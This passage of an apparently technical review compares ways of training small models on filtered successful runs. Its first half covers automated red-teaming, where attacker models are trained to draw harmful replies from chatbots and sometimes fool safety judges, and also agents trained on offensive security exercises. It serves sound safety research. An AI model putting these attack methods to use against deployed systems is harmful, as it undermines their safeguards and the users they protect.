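| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the success rate but beat few-shot prompting by only one percentage point, and its questions were more alike. If both rates come from the 2,598 evaluation questions per method, that gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Reinforcement learning with the weak penalty succeeded far more often, but 78% of its questions contained the same word.

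Since Gopher generated the attacks and was also trained on them, this was one round of self-sampled rejection fine-tuning. *No Offense Taken* (2023) uses the same method and adds a version that fine-tunes on successful few-shot questions. Perez and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter attacker without fine-tuning it. With the same few-shot settings, its questions drew offensive replies 9.8% of the time and were more varied, so an attacker doesn't need to be as large as its target.

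### How filtering narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker uses ten approaches equally often. One works 20% of the time and the other nine work 1% of the time, so 2.9% of attacks succeed. The successful approach supplies

$$\frac{0.1\times0.20}{0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.01}\approx 69\%$$

of the attacks that pass the filter. A student that matches the kept attacks succeeds 14.1% of the time, nearly five times as often as before. After a second round of sampling and filtering, that one approach makes up 98% of the data.

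Suppose the developer fixes the weakness that this approach exploits. The student from the first round would then succeed only 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original attacker, so training would have made the attacker worse at testing the repaired model.

Narrowing matters more for attacks than for ordinary tasks, because an attack can stop working when someone updates the target. Even without an update, the target's replies vary, so only about 14% of the kept attacks in the example would work again if the developer replayed them all.

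Keeping equal numbers of attacks from each approach would restore the variety, but in this simple case it would also remove the whole gain in success rate. A developer who wants both needs an attacker that finds more approaches that work.

### Exploring before filtering

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, separate the search for attacks from the final training. They first train a small attacker with a GFlowNet, a method that samples each output with probability proportional to its reward instead of concentrating on the best one. The reward for an attack $x$ is

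$$R(x)=\exp\!\left(\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\big]\right)\,p_0(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Here $y$ is the target's reply, the first probability comes from a judge model, and $p_0(x)$ is the original attacker's probability of writing $x$. The $p_0(x)$ term favours natural text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between harm and naturalness, and a good balance is hard to find.

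The researchers therefore save the attacks the model tries during this stage and keep those that exceed a threshold on both measures. They then fine-tune the original small model on the kept attacks, using ordinary supervised training (maximum likelihood). Every kept attack counts equally, however far it exceeds the thresholds. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the filter kept 9,021 attacks, and the final training took two hours after almost 42 hours of exploration. The resulting attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time.

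In a separate experiment, the researchers trained attacker models against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 attacks from each on other targets. They used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Gemma-1.1-2b-it | Llama-2-70b-chat | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from public data | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
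| Basic reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet only | 11.6% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning on kept attacks | 85.2% | 77.2% | 22.9% | 66.6% |

Basic reinforcement learning produced almost the same attack every time. That attack worked on the training target and on Mistral-7b but failed completely on the other nine models tested. The filtered attacker did worse on the training target but had some success on all ten other models.

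The first and last rows both use ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting model. The public prompts had not been selected for success against Gemma, which probably explains much of the gap, though the two data sets also differ in source and perhaps in size. Llama-Guard helped select the training attacks and also scored the results, so some of the 85.2% could be attacks that fool Llama-Guard.

When a new target arrives, the developer can also reuse the saved attacks by running them against it, filtering again by the new results and repeating only the short second stage. Lee and colleagues did this for five other models and got higher success rates than by using the old attacker unchanged. This takes much less computation than exploring again, but it can draw only on attacks that the old search tried.

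### Larger teachers on security exercises

Lee and colleagues' attacker, like Gopher, learned from attacks that a copy of the same model had found. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses larger teachers and smaller students, and its agents attack software instead of language models. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a contestant proves success by submitting it. Checking the flag is far less prone to error than having a judge assess a reply.

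The teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted 658 exercises and produced 1,006 successful runs, which covered only 274 exercises, or 42%. To keep easy exercises from dominating, the researchers capped the data at two runs per exercise, which left 486 runs for training. The data contained no runs from the 384 exercises that neither teacher solved, and these were unevenly spread across categories. Even with hints, DeepSeek solved 13.5% of the exercises on exploiting compiled programs, compared with 41.0% of those on cryptography.

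The hints came from write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved an exercise. The researchers found relevant ones for 150 exercises, removed the flags and showed the write-ups to the teachers. This raised Qwen3-Coder's share of solved exercises from 23.9% to 32.5%. They then deleted the write-ups from the training data and checked a fifth of the runs for copied or paraphrased text. Even so, a teacher that has read the solution may go straight to the right file, and a student that copies such runs could learn to guess instead of investigating.

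The researchers tested the students on 323 other exercises, with three attempts at each. The last column shows results from Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that trained the same models on synthetic runs nobody had verified by execution.

| Student | Before training | 486 verified runs | 9,464 unverified runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
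| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest student did about as well as DeepSeek, which scored 30.3% on the same tests. About half of the additional exercises the student solved came from a high-school-level set, so the data helped most on the easiest problems.

Each verified run seems to help much more than an unverified one, since 19 times as many unverified runs raised the 32B score by only another 1.5 points. But a student may learn the most from its first few hundred runs of any kind, and the researchers did not train one on 486 unverified runs for comparison. The result is good evidence that a small agent can learn offensive security from a larger agent's successes. It is weaker evidence about attacks on language models, where the target keeps changing and success is harder to verify.

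### When the judge is wrong

Successful attacks can be as rare as successes on hard tasks, and false successes then make up a similarly large share of the data. Suppose the classifier used by Perez and colleagues caught every offensive reply but also flagged 1% of harmless ones. About 4,800 of the kept questions, or 26%, would then be false successes. An attacker trained on them would learn to provoke the classifier's mistakes as well as the chatbot's. Perez and colleagues recommend having other classifiers or people confirm what an unreliable classifier flags. They also warn that a classifier can miss harmful replies, leaving a whole type of failure out of the data.

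The measured success rate can also depend on what the judge checks for. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. With plain reinforcement learning, 96% of attacks succeeded according to OpenAI's moderation system, which flags unsafe content of any kind. The rate was 0% according to a second judge, which checked whether the reply achieved the specific goal set for that attack. The researchers had not rewarded this attacker for meeting specific goals, so the gap doesn't prove that the moderation system was wrong, but it shows that a developer needs to know what the judge checks for to interpret a success rate.

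That attacker's outputs were also nearly identical. The average distance between its attacks was 0.02, compared with 0.24 for an untrained attacker that succeeded 1% of the time. Beutel and colleagues then added rewards for meeting the goal and for differing in style from the attacker's previous attempts. The distance rose to 0.14, and the success rate fell to 79%. They caution that any such attacker may find weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

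### Three attackers from 2026

Three more recent projects rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and none of their training descriptions includes a warm start on filtered attacks.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to pursue any goal described in words. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on goals it had trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. The judging also differed, with a language model using a rubric to score the goals it had trained on and programs checking for particular signs on the unseen ones. Every attacker scored zero on some unseen goals because automatic rewriting had changed the goal so much that the program was checking for something else. The trained attacker's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

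Qwen3-8B didn't need a warm start, because about a third of its attacks on the familiar goals already succeeded.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, reports a harder case. One of its attackers, Qwen3.5-9B, started with a 0% success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and reached 79.1% with a single message per attack. Its reward was graded instead of pass/fail, and a judge also gave separate scores for how well the attack was written and whether the attacker's reasoning stayed committed to the task. This partial credit let the attacker learn without any initial successes or a warm start.

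Their best attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, could hold a conversation of up to five turns. It succeeded on 90.0% of AdvBench and 91.0% of HarmBench, a similar test, and on 82% to 93% of requests against three models that it had not trained on. GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge during training, but a separate classifier produced these figures, so they are less likely to reflect one judge's errors. The attacks became narrower over training, and two methods for keeping the attacker's word choice varied did not fix this because they don't measure variety in strategy.

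*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attacker that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, a frontier model. The attacker trains against defenders that learn at the same time, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In early experiments with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses led it to probe each one. Attacks found against one of nine defenders often failed when the researchers replayed them on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

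A developer who filters attacks could likewise collect successful ones against several targets and keep some for each, so that one target's weakness doesn't dominate the data. None of these studies tested this with a small student.

### A weak attacker makes a defence look strong

A low attack success rate can mean that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested many attackers against GPT-4.1 on the same AdvBench requests. A model with its refusals removed but no training in attack succeeded 10.8% of the time over several turns, while the trained 14B attacker succeeded 90.0% of the time. A developer who used only the first attacker would have badly overestimated GPT-4.1's defences.

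More attempts don't solve this problem. If an attacker fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to that attacker. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attacker with a novelty bonus scored 0% against Gemma-2b-it, while the filtered attacker scored 85%.

Training against a weak attacker can also leave a defender more vulnerable. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7B defender against a 7B attacker, a separate set of adversarial prompts succeeded 31.7% of the time. With a 14B attacker, the figure fell to 21.2%. Part of the improvement may be due to greater caution, because the second defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones (88.8%, compared with 95.6% for the first).

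A developer can check an attacker by running it on a model with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, the attacker is faulty. But an attacker that passes this check can still miss weaknesses in another model. Lee and colleagues' basic reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against Gemma-2b-it 98.5% of the time but never against the updated Gemma-1.1-2b-it. That result would have suggested that Google had fixed the problem, yet the filtered attacker still succeeded against the updated model 77.2% of the time. A fair test of an updated model therefore needs attacks selected by testing them on that model, from a search broad enough to find more than the old weakness.

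## Comparison with rejection sampling from the student itself

A developer can also leave out the teacher and train a small model on its own successful runs. The success check and the training loss stay the same, but using the student's own runs changes the cost, the number of rounds and what the student can learn.

| | Teacher's successes | Student's own successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of sampling | Usually one | Usually many, each from the updated student |
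| Tasks the student never solves | Useful if the teacher solves them | Supply no runs |
| Main cost | Teacher attempts, which other students can reuse | New student attempts in every round |
| Distance from how the student writes | Often large | Small at the start of each round |

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) proposed comparing the two sources at equal computing cost. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so for runs of similar length,

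$$n_{\text{small}}=\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,n_{\text{large}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of attempts. A 7-billion-parameter student can make ten attempts for the cost of one by a 70-billion-parameter teacher. If the teacher solves a task 60% of the time, the student supplies as many successes for the same cost once its own pass rate reaches 6%. At a pass rate of 1%, its ten attempts all fail 90% of the time.

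The paper favours the weaker model's samples at a fixed budget, but a count of successes doesn't measure their quality. Suppose either model reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning in 1% of attempts. If the teacher solves the task with sound reasoning 60% of the time and the student 6%, these false successes make up under 2% of the teacher's kept runs and 14% of the student's. A developer who pays for a commercial teacher should compare prices instead of parameter counts.

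### How far a student gets on its own successes

Xiong and colleagues compared rejection sampling from the student with reinforcement learning on math problems. In each round, the student attempted each of 1,024 problems four times. RAFT, the plain filtering method, dropped the wrong answers and fine-tuned the student on the correct ones.

A variant called RAFT++ corrects for each batch going out of date as the student trains on it. It weights each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the student wrote it, and stops raising the token's probability once that ratio passes a limit (clipping). The scores below are averages over three mathematics test sets, with 16 answers per problem.

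| Training | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | No | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | No | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforce (basic policy gradient) | Yes | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 53.9 | 29.4 |

Plain filtering achieved 87% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 80% on the LLaMA model. With weighting and clipping, those shares rose to 95% and 88%. With weighting but no clipping, the Qwen model did worse than with plain RAFT. The results have no error margins, so the order of the closest methods is uncertain, but a student that can already solve some problems clearly gains a lot from training on its own successes.

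RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around round 100, after about 410,000 attempts, and GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and improvement slowed once entropy had settled at a low level.

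A student with low entropy writes nearly the same solution each time, so extra attempts find little new. If a student solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 10% if all four attempts are the same.

Training on failures helps to keep this variety. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt leaves more for every other answer, including ones the student has rarely tried, while training on successes alone moves probability towards the correct answers the student happened to sample. Problems that the student has already mastered may reduce variety further under RAFT. At a pass rate of 80%, all four attempts succeed 41% of the time. GRPO then gives all four a score of zero and does not train on them, but RAFT does, which makes those solutions more likely without teaching the student to solve anything new.

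Xiong and colleagues also tested a looser upper limit on the ratio, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The looser limit kept the LLaMA model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ in the later rounds. This supports their explanation, since the student still learned only from successes.

Some failures harmed training. Basic Reinforce gives a failed attempt a reward of −1, so when all four attempts at a problem fail, it makes all four less likely without a better answer to make more likely. Removing those problems improved Reinforce more than any other single change in the LLaMA experiments. GRPO ignores such problems automatically, which explained most of its advantage over Reinforce. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Failures therefore seem most useful when the student has also solved the same problem, because the update can then favour one attempt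 over another.

None of these students learned from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't test whether a teacher's successes narrow the range of methods a student uses as quickly as the student's own successes do. A teacher's runs could even add variety by introducing methods the student would not have tried.

### Small students with and without a teacher

*Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 students to call software tools, using teachers from the same model family. It compared GRPO with imitation of complete teacher runs and with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts. In the table, the warm start used 400 expert examples, and the scores are overall results on two tests of tool use.

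| Student and test | Before | GRPO | Warm start, then GRPO | Teacher imitation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, BFCL | 10.4 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| 1.5B, BFCL | 11.1 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| 3B, BFCL | 20.4 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 0.5B, API-Bank | 21.1 | 45.7 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 45.2 |
| 1.5B, API-Bank | 52.1 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| 3B, API-Bank | 35.2 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 62.1 |

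On BFCL, the smallest student gained almost nothing from GRPO and six points from imitating a teacher. On API-Bank, where it started at 21.1, GRPO beat imitation by 11 points. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a student can already do, while a teacher can supply abilities the student lacks. For the 3B student, GRPO and imitation were nearly equal on both tests.

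Even so, GRPO raised the smallest student from 0% to 56% on one group of BFCL tasks. Its reward gave partial credit for calls with the right tool or the right arguments, so the student could learn before it completed a task. The teacher supplied a run for every training prompt, so the table compares ways of learning from a teacher and provides little evidence about the success filter.

### Forgetting earlier skills

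Training on one task can make a model worse at others. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured this forgetting under three kinds of training: on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on correct answers sampled once from the student itself before training, and with GRPO. The students had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers then evaluated them on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests.

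This study directly compares fine-tuning on a teacher's filtered answers with fine-tuning on the student's own successful ones. Both caused more forgetting than GRPO. On instruction following, the teacher's answers raised the target score more than GRPO did, but they also caused more forgetting than the student's own answers. A single batch of the student's successes was not enough to prevent forgetting. Sampling new ones at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially and was more efficient than sampling after every training step.

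Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which one hump of a probability distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. Fitting samples from the new task, as fine-tuning does, pulled probability away from the old hump, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the model's second hump onto the new task and left the first almost untouched. But this advantage depends on the model having two humps. With only one, fine-tuning lost 0.64 of the overlap and reinforcement learning lost 0.70.

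In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge the claim that the source of the data matters most. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, changing one thing at a time. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, either along the teacher's runs or along its own. The best average accuracy over three tasks was 73% with the teacher's runs and 72% with the student's.

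The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the runs.

The direction of the KL divergence, the measure of mismatch, mattered more for accuracy. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, which penalises the student for missing tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. It ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, which penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The student's own runs did help on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

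The two studies may disagree because they gave students different amounts of information. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but their student fell short on the target task. They trained it only on the tokens in each answer, whereas Piskorz and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities, which may have let them learn as much from smaller updates. A developer who buys text from a commercial teacher is closer to Chen and colleagues' setting. In either case, a low learning rate is worth trying first because it takes much less compute than sampling new runs throughout training.

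Training on a teacher's successes can cause forgetting even when the teacher is the same size as the student. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Fine-tuning the student on this teacher's successful programs led to lower coding scores and more forgetting than using the teacher to guide the student's own attempts.

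Developers can also use self-generated successes to preserve skills a model learned in earlier training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer some old prompts, keeps the answers that earn a high reward and mixes them into training on the new task. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to the model having written the answers itself. However, replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so filtering for success seems to matter too.

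A long warm start may limit what reinforcement learning can repair afterwards. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine four playing cards into the number 24, then changed the values of the face cards. The Llama model's success rate under the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in fine-tuning and fell to 9.0% by the end. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%, but could not undo the damage when fine-tuning had gone on too long. This evidence is weak because it comes from a rough draft about a single game, but it is a reason to test intermediate versions of a student before choosing one for reinforcement learning.

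### Teacher runs that the student could almost have written

Several hybrid methods use the teacher only where the student needs it. *TREK* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first has the student attempt each problem 16 times. If the student succeeds more than twice, the problem stays in ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise, the teacher gets four attempts.

The success check removes the teacher's failures, and the method then ranks the remaining runs by how likely the student would have been to write them. Each run's score is its average negative log-probability per token under the student, so a lower score means the student was more likely to write that run. An average of 0.4 corresponds to a typical token probability of 67%, and an average of 1.1 to 33%. The average excludes the lowest 10% of token values, so that stock phrases don't lower the score too much, and the highest 2%, so that one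 rare word doesn't raise it too much. The method keeps the two runs with the lowest scores, fine-tunes the student on them for one pass, and returns the problem to GRPO.

Xu and colleagues compared this with GRPO alone, using the same number of student updates. With DeepSeek-V4 as the teacher, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 47.9 to 51.1 on AIME 2024 and from 36.9 to 40.3 on AIME 2025. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 75.8% to 82.8% on ALFWorld's household tasks, and from 12.5% to 26.7% on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. The agent scores are averages over ten complete training runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this field.

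Xu and colleagues did not train a student on all of the teacher's successes, so none of these gains is measured against plain teacher imitation. It is unclear how much the student benefits from the ranking and how much from just having teacher runs on hard problems.

Part of the benefit of the teacher's help is faster training, since GRPO alone reached about 85% on ALFWorld when trained for much longer. On one type of task, GRPO alone raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 63.2%, compared with 71.1% with the teacher's help. The test set averages only about 20 tasks per type, so the measured 0% may mean only that the agent rarely succeeded before training.

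The teacher can also be the student itself with a better prompt. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3 summarise its past mistakes in about 40 rules, such as checking every solution after squaring an equation. The teacher had these rules in its prompt, and the student trained on the teacher's successful runs without seeing the rules. The gains were smaller than with DeepSeek-V4 as the teacher, with Qwen3-8B reaching 49.6 and 38.5 on the two AIME sets.

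### Correcting the student's earliest error

A teacher can instead repair the student's attempt where it went wrong. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correction to Mastery*, first fine-tune the student on a small set of correct teacher runs so it can use its tools. The student then attempts new tasks alone. When it gets a wrong answer, the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, finds and replaces the first mistaken step, and the student continues from there. If the student goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five times in all.

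This stage also fine-tunes only on attempts that end in a correct answer. Most of these attempts needed just one correction, so the student wrote most of the text it later trained on. In ReTerm's recoveries, by contrast, the mistake stays in the history and the teacher finishes the run.

The plain imitation baseline also used only correct teacher runs, so this is the best available comparison of the two. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics and factual questions.

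| Student | Teacher's successes | Corrected student runs | Corrections, then reinforcement learning | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.3 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 40.2 | 47.5 | 41.5 |

Fine-tuning on corrected runs beat plain imitation by 2.9 to 3.6 points. The gain was similar in three students, which makes it more credible, although two of the eight tests have only 30 problems each. GRPO alone did about as well as fine-tuning on corrections for the 3B student and better for the other two, so the corrections helped most as preparation for reinforcement learning. Most of the GRPO scores come from an earlier paper, and differences in its set-up could explain some of the gaps.

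The reinforcement learning stage also uses some of the tasks that stayed unsolved after five corrections. For corrected tasks, the student starts just before its original mistake instead of at the beginning. A correct final answer earns the full reward. Otherwise, the student gets a smaller reward for repeating the teacher's correction, or a still smaller one for avoiding the old mistake. Without the late start, the 7B student's average fell from 50.8 to 48.4, and without the partial rewards it fell to 49.7.

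Lyu and colleagues also tested the 7B student on 200 held-out mathematics problems that it had failed even with the teacher's corrections. It solved 17.3% of them after fine-tuning and 24.3% after reinforcement learning. The starting rate of 0% exaggerates the improvement, because they chose problems the original student had failed, and it might have solved some on another try.

### Scoring the student's own runs

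In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole run and the teacher rates each token. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) describes the usual score for token $y_t$ as

$$A_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid h_t),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $p_\theta$ the student's, and $h_t$ the problem together with everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student answers 47 + 85 with 122, to which it gives a probability of 60% and the teacher 1%. Treating the answer as one token, the score is −4.1, so training makes that answer less likely. If the student writes 132, with probabilities of 30% for the student and 98% for the teacher, the score is +1.2.

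On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, even in a run that fails. But the teacher must be able to judge text it would never have written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a capable teacher can mislead the student after a mistake. For example, if the student has already written that 7 + 5 = 11, the teacher may give a high probability to 131, which follows from the error. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* therefore argues for training teachers to continue from a student's faulty reasoning to a correct answer.

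The gain from on-policy distillation over plain teacher imitation varies widely. Gao, Luo and colleagues found that on-policy distillation scored 10.6 points higher on API-Bank for the smallest student and about 3 points higher for the other two. On BFCL, the differences were between −0.3 and +0.6 points. Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent advantage either. The method may be most useful for students that make many mistakes the teacher wouldn't, but these results are too few to establish that.

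Xu and colleagues also found that when a model acted as its own teacher, on-policy distillation scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than their method on AIME 2024 at every model size. They argue that scoring a student's attempts helps little on problems where the student almost never comes near a solution.

Token scores can discourage a bad word, but they don't show the student a complete correction. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to fix this by having the teacher write longer corrections from the states that the student reaches. The length of the corrections is adjustable, with ordinary fine-tuning on teacher runs at one extreme and something close to token scoring at the other. On ALFWorld, the method improved the average success rate by 13.4 points over standard on-policy distillation. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning.

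Token scores also require the teacher's probabilities, which commercial developers often don't provide. *OVD* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that storing these probabilities over the whole vocabulary takes about 160 GB for 32 runs of 8,192 tokens. In its method, the teacher instead rates each run from 0 to 9. The student keeps its own runs that meet a threshold, teacher runs replace the others, and GRPO trains the student on the mixture. If five of eight runs fall short, the student learns from three of its own and five of the teacher's. The teacher's share shrinks as the student improves. The paper reports gains of up to 12.9 points over existing methods on web questions, but that figure is not a comparison with plain imitation.

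### A choice for three students

Suppose a developer has 1,024 training problems, a reliable pass/fail check and a teacher that solves most of the problems. Three students each make four attempts at every problem, for 4,096 attempts per student. The students' pass rates are 0%, 5% and 60%.

The student at 0% should start with the teacher's successes, since it has none of its own. After 4,096 failures, its true average pass rate is probably below 0.1%. The developer should first check that the cause isn't a short token limit or a strict output format. If neither is the cause, there is strong evidence for using a teacher, both from the arithmetic of the warm start and from the robot tasks that stayed at zero under reinforcement learning alone. Partial credit or easier problems could sometimes replace the teacher. The evidence for keeping the warm start short is weaker, but a pass rate of a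 few percent is enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

When the student's success rate is 5%, the developer needs to know how the student's roughly 205 successes are spread across the problems. If the student has a 5% chance on every problem, about 190 problems have at least one success, and reinforcement learning can build on them. If it always solves 51 problems and never solves the other 973, its average is the same, but its successes contain nothing about the problems it can't yet solve. Sixteen attempts per problem would distinguish these cases, because the first student would solve about 56% of the problems at least once and the second only 5%.

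For either kind of 5% student, the evidence moderately favours brief fine-tuning on teacher runs for the hard problems, followed by GRPO. Xu and colleagues' results support this over GRPO alone for a fixed amount of training, although longer training may close much of the gap. Corrected student runs are a good alternative if the teacher can step in partway through an attempt, and there is better evidence that they outperform plain imitation, by about three points.

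The student at 60% should learn mainly from its own runs. It already produces about 2,460 successes per round, and they are closer to how it writes than a teacher's would be. GRPO is probably better than success filtering for long training because it keeps more variety, but plain filtering is simpler and gets most of the gain. The evidence for this is only moderate. Xiong and colleagues' students began well below 60%. The 1.5B tool-use student, which began at 52.1 on API-Bank, gained 2.2 points from GRPO alone and 8.6 when it was first trained on expert examples.

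A student that averages 60% can also have problems that it never solves. The developer can find these with the test from *TREK*, which sends a problem to the teacher if the student succeeds in at most two of 16 attempts. A problem that the student really solves 60% of the time would be sent to the teacher by chance only about once in 8,000 cases, so the teacher would spend almost all of its attempts on problems that are much harder than average for the student.
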